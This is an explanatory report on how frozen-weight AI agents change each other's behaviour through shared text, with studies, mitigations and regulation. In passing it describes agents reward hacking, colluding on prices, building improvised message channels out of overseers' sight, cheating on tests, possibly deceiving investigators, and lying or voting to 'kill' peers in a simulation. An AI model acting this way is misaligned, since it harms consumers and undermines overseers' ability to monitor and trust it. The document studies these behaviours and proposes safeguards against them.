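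By April 2026, newer models no longer showed the bliss state. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports on 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Long strings of celebratory affirmations and symbols appeared in 32% of the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, and in none for models from the 4.5 generation onwards. The 2025 card described the state more broadly, which may partly explain why its figure was higher.

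The newer models still drifted, but toward different topics and endings. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether the exchange was a performance, and 57% of its conversations shrank to single emoji. 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. Across models, the copies sometimes first invented a small task but dropped it within a few turns.

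Since the setup was much the same each time, the differences between end states must come mainly from the models. Their weights determined where a conversation tended to end up after many rounds of exchange. The shared-training explanation accounts for this kind of behaviour well.

### Strategies passed on as text

Drift can also combine with selection, in which some texts survive and others disappear. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this with the donor game, a standard test of whether people help those who have helped others. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds in random pairs. In each pair, the donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents alternated roles and never met the same partner again, so a recipient couldn't give anything back to its donor.

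Giving greatly benefits the group. If every donor gave everything, each recipient would have 10 + 20 = 30 units after the first round and each donor none. The amount would then double in each of the remaining 11 rounds, leaving half the agents with 30 × 2<sup>11</sup> = 61,440 units each and the other half with none, an average of 30,720. But a single agent does best by keeping its units while others give. Cooperation can last only if donors give less to agents that have given little to others.

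Each donor's prompt included the share of its resources that the current recipient had given away in the previous round. It also included the share that the agent who received that donation had given in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

Before the first game, each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy. After the game, the six richest agents survived and the software replaced the other six. The replacements read the survivors' strategies and scores and were told to modify this advice into their own strategy. This continued for ten generations. The weights never changed, but the strategies could evolve by selection because they varied, passed from agent to agent and survived according to their success.

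Each model had five runs, and all the agents in a run used the same model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resources rose over the generations, though only three of the runs achieved much cooperation. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting improvement, and in several of its runs resources rose and then crashed. With GPT-4o, resources fell slightly in every run.

The strategies changed accordingly. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to give 40% in the first round, while one in the tenth planned to give 62% and had a detailed formula for later rounds that reduced donations to recipients that had given little. In the corresponding GPT-4o examples, the opening donation fell from 20% to 6%.

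Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a certain level of generosity at the start. In the two Claude runs that failed, agents gave an average of 44% and 47% in the first generation, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. The pattern is plausible, but with only five runs, the two failed runs would have the lowest starting averages one time in ten even if starting generosity made no difference.

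In another version, a donor could spend units to take twice as many from the recipient. Claude groups became richer although they used this punishment in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in about 14% and became much poorer, while GPT-4o changed little.

It is uncertain how much of the change came from selection, because each model may also have its own tendency when asked to modify earlier advice. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes call this observation anecdotal. Choosing the survivors at random would separate the two causes, because it would remove selection while new agents still modified the advice.

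The donor game is closer to co-adaptation than the telephone game is, because donors respond to what others have done and whether a strategy survives depends on the strategies around it. Over the generations, the population therefore adapts to itself through text. Models from 2024 differed widely in this respect, but the results can't be used to rank current models or to draw conclusions about groups that mix several models.

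### An agent and its own record

Some of the best-known warnings about agents that change after release involve only one agent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses "misevolution" to mean harm that arises as an agent changes its own model, memory, tools or way of working. Of these changes, only those to the model alter its weights. The reported harms include weakened safety training, insecure tools that agents create and reuse, and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure was for. These harms appeared even in agents built on leading models, and prompts meant to prevent them only partly worked.

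When such a change comes through memory, the agent is adapting to its own record, which isn't co-adaptation because the record has no behaviour to change.

Reward hacking can also arise within a single context, from feedback the agent reads. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. Suppose an agent writes a shop's social media posts, and its context lists earlier posts with the number of replies each received. If angry posts get more replies, the agent may write angrier ones each week, even though nobody told it to. As long as the readers' tastes stay the same, only the agent adapts. But if the readers are other agents that also imitate whatever gets replies, each agent's posts change what the others write, so the agents adapt to each other.

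### Weak influence on Moltbook

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found almost no signs that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were changing one another. Agents there publish posts, comment on them and vote, so the site seems an ideal place for drift. The study covered 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments, from the site's launch in late January 2026 to February 8.

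The study's main method was to convert each post into a vector so that posts with similar meanings had similar vectors. After the first few days, the average vector for the whole site hardly moved, so the overall mix of subjects was stable. Individual posts stayed very different from one another and did not form tighter clusters over time. New words and phrases kept appearing while others dropped out of use.

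Li and colleagues then compared the first half of each agent's posts with the second half, for every agent with at least ten posts. Most agents changed only modestly. Those that posted most changed least, though this may be partly because an average over more posts is less affected by chance. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

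The researchers also tested whether agents learned from votes. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent and picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. If the agent was learning what others liked, its next ten posts should have moved closer to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the comparison with the scores shuffled among the posts. The real and shuffled results were nearly the same, and both centred on zero. On this evidence, the spiral of increasingly angry posts did not occur, at least not on average.

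The test most relevant to co-adaptation concerned comments. When an agent commented on a post p, Li and colleagues measured how similar its own posts were to p before and after:

$$\Delta = \text{sim}(\text{next 20 posts},\, p) - \text{sim}(\text{previous 20 posts},\, p)$$

A positive Δ means that the agent's posts became more like the one it had commented on. This could happen because everyone was discussing the same news, so the researchers repeated the calculation with random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on. Again, both sets of results centred on zero and largely overlapped, so commenting had no measurable effect on what the agent posted later.

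This test covers influence in only one direction, but it found none, which counts against mutual influence too. Li and colleagues conclude that what an agent writes seems to depend on its model or its initial prompt, not on its contact with other agents.

The researchers also found no lasting leaders. Different agents attracted the most attention from day to day. The researchers published 45 posts asking for notable users or posts, of which 30 received no comments and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts.

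The Moltbook study is the strongest evidence against the idea that agents become more alike whenever they read each other's text. The sample was large, the agents were not in a laboratory, and both tests of influence had sensible baselines. Agents on Moltbook could ignore nearly everything they read without penalty, whereas agents in the naming game earned points for matching their partners.

Some limits of the study make its conclusion less general. The vectors mostly capture what a post is about, so they would miss many changes in conduct. An agent that had switched from "total" to "sum" in a program would score almost the same. Li and colleagues also removed any post that appeared in identical form more than 1,000 times. This is a reasonable way to remove spam, but if different agents posted the copies, it would also remove the clearest cases of copying.

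A few accounts may also have strongly affected the results. The three most active commenters wrote about a quarter of all comments, more than 125,000 each in twelve days. Accounts that comment this often are probably not reading attentively, and if they supplied many of the cases in the comment test, they would pull the average towards zero. Giving each agent equal weight in the average would show whether this happened.

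Twelve days may also be too short for drift to appear. Another possible explanation for the site's stable average is its starting point. The telephone game began with human texts, whereas models wrote Moltbook's posts from the start, so the average may already have been near where it would settle. That would explain why the site as a whole stayed stable, but not why comments and votes didn't affect individual agents.

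Agents on Moltbook did coordinate on one thing, schemes for minting digital tokens, which they took up in thousands of posts. Li and colleagues describe this as spontaneous and suggest that coordination can arise quickly when interaction is tied directly to incentives. This agrees with the experiments on names and prices.

### Groups that run for months

A longer record comes from the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest in which agents use a group chat, email and documents to pursue shared goals, such as opening online shops and reducing global poverty. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed it as an outside observer. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and grew in a little over a year to 27 agents working eight hours a day.

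After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary, so later summaries build on earlier ones. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the warning that a result is unconfirmed, the warning has only a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries, while the result itself may still be there. Kozobarich describes this pattern, in which a conclusion outlasts the doubts about it. One agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote of its memory, "I will act as though the compression is lossless."

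Kozobarich is more concerned about invented details spreading than about one agent drifting alone. Other agents may pick up an invented detail, record it in their own documents and base decisions on it. The message board of July 2026 shows that this can happen, since hundreds of agents there relied on one mistaken reading of a paper. She explains the danger for the Village but doesn't measure how often it occurs there.

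She also reports that the agents often don't read what the others have written, which works against drift. They write guides for newcomers without directing newcomers to them, and they record lessons that they later have to learn again. Even after the agents could search the Village's history, it did not become part of their working knowledge. Kozobarich cites TerraLingua, a study in which agents in a simulated world could leave written artifacts for others. The artifacts made information more stable only when later agents read and reused them. Agents can't be influenced by shared text that none of them read, which may also help explain the results from Moltbook.

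The Village has no control group, and its goals and members keep changing. Newer models have joined, so a change in the group's behaviour may come from new weights as well as from text the agents exchanged.

The claims about Emergence World 2 are bolder and have less evidence behind them. Emergence, a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications, created the simulation, and the published account relies on what the company says. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that the company ran seven identical worlds for 16 days with different agents, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It then introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns.

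The company reports that agents in the simulation gave in to social pressure, accepted false information from one another without checking it, and voted to "kill" another agent. They also developed a language that human observers found hard to follow. Its researchers say the agents adapted over time as they interacted.

That may be true, but Barkley's report gives no figures for it and mentions no comparison with agents working alone. The company's own shocks could have caused many of the changes without any influence between agents. Differences between the worlds are also hard to interpret if each ran only once. In the donor game, five runs with the same model and rules ended with very different levels of cooperation.

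## What limits co-adaptation when the weights are already frozen

Agents with frozen weights can still change one another's behavior through text, but freezing the weights prevents adaptation through weight updates and makes adaptation through text easier to inspect and undo. To limit co-adaptation further, a developer has to change what agents remember, what they can read, which agents they interact with, or what they gain from their actions.

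### The case for freezing

The greatest benefit of freezing the weights is that it stops the slow loop, in which training reinforces habits the agents have developed. OpenAI's investigators found that training had reinforced the use of improvised message channels. A habit that began with a few agents' notes probably became part of the model, so deleting the notes couldn't remove it. With frozen weights, a note can affect an agent only if the agent reads it or reads something based on it. This protection lasts until the developer releases a new version. If the developer trains that version on transcripts of the old one, the slow loop resumes, with one cycle per release.

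A limited context also restricts how much experience can affect an agent at once. When the memory is very short, a developer can test every possible state, as Ashery and colleagues did with the 1,024 histories of five interactions in their naming game. With 50 remembered interactions there would be 4<sup>50</sup> histories, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, too many to test more than a tiny sample. A long-lived memory weakens the restriction because the software can pick passages from a store of any size. The context window then limits how much an agent reads at each step, but not how old the text is or who wrote it.

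Frozen weights make later problems easier to investigate, because the deployed model is the same one that passed the tests. If an agent misbehaves after three months, the developer can load a copy of its memory into the same model, rerun the decision many times and change one note at a time. Fish and colleagues' implantation test worked this way, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* points out that such experiments are impossible with people. The original test results are less useful for predicting the agent's behavior, since they apply only to memories like those tested. A developer can retest the agent with its current memory, but if other agents can write to that memory, the result may be out of date within minutes.

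The part of a frozen agent that changes is text, which people can read, whereas a list of changed weights means little without special tools. But there may be far too much text for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read much of the July message board, including one that had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, they don't believe this agent deceived them, but they can't confirm it. Even when a memory is short and readable, a reader can misjudge its effect. Llama 3.1 agents responded very differently to two records of failure that were identical except that the letters Q and M were swapped.

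A frozen agent is also easy to reset, because a developer can delete one note from its memory and keep the rest. A developer can undo training by restoring saved weights, but a training update mixes the effects of many experiences, so removing just one is harder. However, deleting an agent's memory doesn't undo what the agent has changed elsewhere. Its next task may begin with a project folder it helped write, or with a price that a rival set in response to its own.

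### Resetting private memory

A reset breaks the loop at the point where an agent's history carries its partner's past actions into its next decision. How much this achieves depends on how fast the agents adapt between resets. In the two-name example, a mismatch survives each round with probability q = 1 − 2s(1−s). If the software wipes both memories every K rounds, the average probability of disagreement is

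$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=0}^{K-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,q^n = \frac{1-q^K}{2K(1-q)}$$

With a reset every ten rounds, agents still agree 90% of the time when s = 0.5 and 61% of the time when s = 0.97. A reset every round would hold both pairs at 50%. A nightly reset therefore has little effect on agents that can settle on a name within an hour.

Resets may also return agents to the stage when they respond to each other most. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, an agent's price followed its rival's previous price three to four times as strongly in the first 150 rounds as in rounds 101 to 300, by which time most prices had settled.

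It also matters whether the agents in a group are reset together or one at a time. Suppose 24 agents have agreed on a letter and the software wipes the memory of one of them. The next agent it meets will still use the letter. If the reset agent picks a different one, it will probably switch, as Llama 3.1 agents did 97% of the time after a first failure. The convention could therefore survive if the agents are reset one by one, even after all the original memories of it are gone, but resetting them all at once would remove it unless they can read it somewhere else. De Marzo and colleagues' groups reached agreement without any private memory.

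Resetting an agent's memory can make it perform worse. A full reset would erase all that Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent gained from its retained transcripts. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agent did worse without its notes even when it was the only seller and had nobody to collude with.

A selective reset might lose less useful information. The lessons that helped Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent concerned apps, code and databases, so a developer could keep notes of that sort and delete only what an agent has recorded about other agents. Separating the two would be harder in a market, where a rival's price is both useful business information and the signal that sustains high prices. A developer could also store less detail, and summaries did lower prices in a small test by Bichler and colleagues.

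### Dividing and controlling shared memory

Deleting a shared memory removes what stateless agents have inherited from one another, including useful discoveries as well as mistakes. Agents with private memories can write some of it back, and agents without them may start a new store, as happened within days after OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July 2026.

A developer can instead divide the memory so that each group of agents sees only its own part. Recall the task that requires two discoveries, where each agent has a 1% chance of making the one it is looking for. With one memory for all 1,200 agents, they almost certainly find both. Now divide them into 12 groups of 100, each with half its members looking for each discovery. The chance that a particular group finds both is

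$$\bigl(1 - 0.99^{50}\bigr)^2 \approx 0.16$$

and the chance that at least one group does is 87%. A false claim can now mislead at most 100 agents instead of 1,200, but a useful result also stays within its group, so on average only 16% of agents end up with both discoveries. A person could review the successful group's result and pass it to the others, which would recover much of the benefit.

Dividing a population of agents into smaller groups limits how far a convention or an error can spread, but it doesn't prevent one from forming. Agents within each group can still adapt to one another, perhaps more easily than before the split. When De Marzo and colleagues' software split 150 Llama 3 agents that couldn't agree, the smaller groups became stable.

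Restricting what agents can read and write can limit co-adaptation more, because agents must influence each other to co-adapt. If agents can read a folder but only people can write to it, the agents may adapt to its contents but can't use it to adapt to one another. If every agent can add reports but none can read them, people can collect what the agents learn without it spreading among the agents. Both arrangements give up the quick exchange that makes a team of agents useful, so a developer might reserve them for information that could do harm if it spread.

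The pricing experiments give some evidence about the effect of restricting what agents can read, since agents charged lower prices when they couldn't see their rivals' prices. Rivals still influenced each agent through its sales. Removing that influence would require hiding an agent's sales from it, and then it could hardly learn to set prices.

Access controls don't change agents' motives. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July incident, told Axios that only securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She wants common standards for building models that have no motive to cheat on tests. That would mean training models differently and replacing the frozen weights.

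Another measure is to record where each stored claim came from, including who wrote it, when, and on what evidence. If each independent report of a claim doubles the odds that it is true, ten such reports multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. But if nine of the ten agents copied the first, the odds should only double. Without a record of sources, a reader can't tell these cases apart. With one, hundreds of agents on the July message board could have seen that their belief in a second check went back to one reading of one paper.

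Recording sources does not break the loop, since agents still read and answer one another. It helps only if the model gives less weight to repeated or doubtful claims, which a developer would have to test with that model. The agents lose little useful adaptation, because everything stays in the memory, though the labels take up some of the context. Recording sources also makes deletion more precise, since a person who finds a false claim can trace and remove the entries that rest on it.

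### Mixing models and limiting peers

When all agents run on the same model, they are likely to respond to the same text in the same way. Mixing models reduces this similarity, but it doesn't reliably reduce co-adaptation. Let the two agents in the naming example switch with different probabilities, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>. A mismatch then ends in a given round with probability

$$s_1(1-s_2) + s_2(1-s_1)$$

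Two agents take about 17 rounds to agree if both switch 97% of the time, or if both switch 3% of the time. If one switches 97% of the time and the other 3%, their chance of agreeing in a given round is 0.94, so they usually agree after a single round, with one leading and the other following. Keppo and colleagues saw something similar when they paired a larger pricing model with a smaller one, which slowed coordination but hardly lowered prices.

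Mixing models still helps against mistakes that come from one model's weights, because a second model may not make them. However, the developer then has to test and maintain several models, some of which may be worse at the task.

Limiting how many peers an agent sees slows the spread of text only if the limit also determines which peers it meets. Agents in the naming game remembered five interactions, yet groups of 200 reached consensus because partners kept changing. If 1,000 agents form a circle and each reads only its two neighbours, a message needs 500 steps to reach the far side. If each agent instead reads ten others picked at random, a message can reach most of the group in three or four steps. A claim with a 90% chance of surviving each retelling has a 73% chance of surviving three steps and almost no chance of surviving 500. Useful discoveries would also fade on the way around the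 circle, and neighbours could still develop local conventions.

Showing an agent fewer peers would have made agreement easier for some of the older models in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, because those models followed majorities more strongly in small groups. Limiting peers can also backfire in a market, where fewer sellers generally means less competition. Adding a seller has been one of the more effective measures against high prices.

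### A warning, a penalty and an additional seller

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (September 2026), Abdullah Garra compared three ways to lower the prices set by two competing agents. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 in Fish and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. They kept their plans, insights and last 100 rounds of market history throughout, so a memory reset could not explain any drop in prices.

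Before trying the measures, Garra ran the market 21 times with each of Fish and colleagues' two prompts. The profit prompt again produced higher prices than the sales prompt, but the effect was weaker than with GPT-4. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and 29% with the sales prompt.

The simplest measure changed only the instructions, adding a two-sentence warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalize sustained high prices.

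The second measure reduced the profits that agents saw. It followed Joseph Harrington's economic model of cartels, in which damages grow with the harm done to buyers. In each round, seller i lost

$$\phi^t X_i^t, \qquad X_i^t = 0.9\,X_i^{t-1} + 0.15\,\max(0,\; p_i^t - 1.47)\, q_i^t$$

where X is the seller's accumulated overcharge, p its price and q its sales. The factor φ represents the probability of detection. It stays at zero for the first 24 rounds, then starts from 0.02 and rises when prices stay high or increase. Garra subtracted the expected penalty every round instead of drawing fines at random.

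At a sustained monopoly price of 1.92, φ is 0.66. By these formulas, each seller earns 33.75 before the penalty but only about 17 after it, less than the 22.3 available at the competitive price. Collusion at a lower price is still profitable, since each seller keeps about 27 if both charge about 1.65.

The third measure added a seller run by a simple program, not a language model, that picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round and took customers from the two agents. Adding this seller lowers the competitive price for the agents from 1.47 to 1.39. The table gives the results of seven runs per prompt for each measure, averaged over the last 50 rounds.

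| | Competitive price | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, sales prompt | Runs above the competitive price, profit prompt | Runs above the competitive price, sales prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 1.47 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Additional seller | 1.39 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

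With the profit prompt, the warning removed roughly half of the price increase. With the sales prompt, the average price rose slightly and more runs ended above the competitive level, though with seven runs this may be chance. A change in instructions is easy to make and doesn't alter the agents' memory, but its effect depends on the rest of the prompt and on the model.

The penalty brought prices close to the competitive level, and below the 1.65 that would have served the sellers best. The agents didn't know about the penalty and saw only their reduced profits. A search of their plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. If they lowered their prices because of what they read about past profits, the penalty worked through the same in-context learning that lets agents collude. Wiping their memories every round would have made it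 much harder for them to learn that high prices were no longer profitable.

The additional seller lowered prices the most, to below the new competitive level, so the agents were giving up profit. It is unclear how much of the drop came from disrupting the agents' adaptation to each other and how much came from added competition. A program that always charged 1.47 would help separate the two, because it would add almost the same competition without the random variation. Garra notes that a regulator can't easily put a real seller into a market.

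The agents' plans were a poor guide to their prices. Garra counted 1,610 sentences about price wars without any measure, 503 with the warning, 670 with the penalty and 160 with the additional seller, and concludes that all three measures reduced such language. But the baseline count appears to cover 42 runs, and each of the others only 14. If so, the averages per run are about 38, 36, 48 and 11. Agents facing the penalty would then have written about price wars more often than agents in the baseline runs while charging less, and a regulator who monitored only the plans would have thought the penalty had failed.

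All of this evidence comes from one model, and models have differed greatly in other pricing experiments. The reported significance tests compare the two prompts under each measure, not each measure with the baseline. The gap between the prompts was no longer significant under any of the three measures, but seven runs are too few to show that it had disappeared. Garra calls the estimates exploratory. They support the modest conclusion that changing what agents gain from high prices can work better than warning them, even when their memories stay intact.

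### Rules about systems that keep learning

Some rules for AI products treat a system differently if it keeps learning after release. Suppose a hospital uses a frozen model to pick out urgent scans, and the software saves a note whenever a doctor corrects the model. After a month of notes, the system may classify the same scan differently, although its weights haven't changed.

In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, released a discussion paper titled *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The paper calls an algorithm "locked" if identical inputs always produce identical results and the algorithm "does not change with use". An adaptive algorithm "changes its behavior using a defined learning process". The FDA published the paper for discussion only and stated that it was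 not even draft guidance.

Whether the hospital's system meets the first condition depends on whether the notes count as part of the input. If they don't, the system fails the condition, because the notes can change its answer to the same scan. If they do, the same input gives the same probabilities, though a model that draws its tokens at random may still give different answers. The second condition is harder to meet because the system of model and notes changes with use, even though the model doesn't. One of the FDA's examples of a locked algorithm is a static look-up table, and the notes aren't static, since they grow with every correction. The most natural reading is that the hospital has a locked model inside a system that isn't locked, but this is an interpretation, not an FDA ruling.

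The agency's current policy relies less on that distinction. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device, how the manufacturer will test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's latest guidance on such plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), also covers when a change still requires a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

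FDA guidance generally isn't legally enforceable, as the agency notes in the earlier edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). That edition uses "continuous learning" for when software automatically makes "modifications to the AI model". If the model is only the weights, saving a doctor's correction isn't continuous learning. But predetermined change control plans cover device changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and a note that makes the system miss an urgent scan plainly could. A cautious manufacturer might therefore include the memory in its plan. The edition also suggests "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates and asks manufacturers to explain changes that differ from one site to another. Both requests suit a memory that grows separately in each hospital, though applying them to stored notes is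 again an interpretation.

The FDA may soon address agents more directly. It is taking comments until October 19 on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). In a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the agency accepts that methods designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices, because the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test. The agency also asks whether agents that take many steps, use outside tools and leave less room for human review need extra evaluation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

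According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, the proposals in that paper include testing the deployed configuration before release and repeating the benchmarks periodically afterwards. Repeated tests could detect the effects of a changing memory, but only if the testers load the memory that the hospital is using. A fresh copy of the system would give the same results as on the first day. These proposals are not yet policy, and Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

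The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. The word "may" means that a system can fall under the Act without adapting. Article 15(4) adds a requirement for high-risk systems that do continue to learn after release. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and deal with any such feedback loops.

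On a narrow reading, learning means training, so a frozen agent with a memory is exempt from this requirement. A broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because an agent that saves its conclusions and reads them later has the kind of feedback loop the article describes. The hospital's system could repeat an early mistake about one group of patients because the mistake is in its notes. The wording allows both readings, and a court or regulator would have to choose.

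Even the broader reading would leave out much of the co-adaptation in the experiments, because Article 15(4) concerns biased outputs from high-risk systems, and an agent that sets prices for an ordinary shop is probably not high-risk under the Act. Recital 155, in the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closer to the problem. It refers to systems that "continue to 'learn'" after release (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu), but it also calls on all providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use and, where relevant, to analyse their "interaction with other AI systems". That request applies whether or not a system learns, so it would cover two frozen agents in a hospital that change how they work in response to each other.
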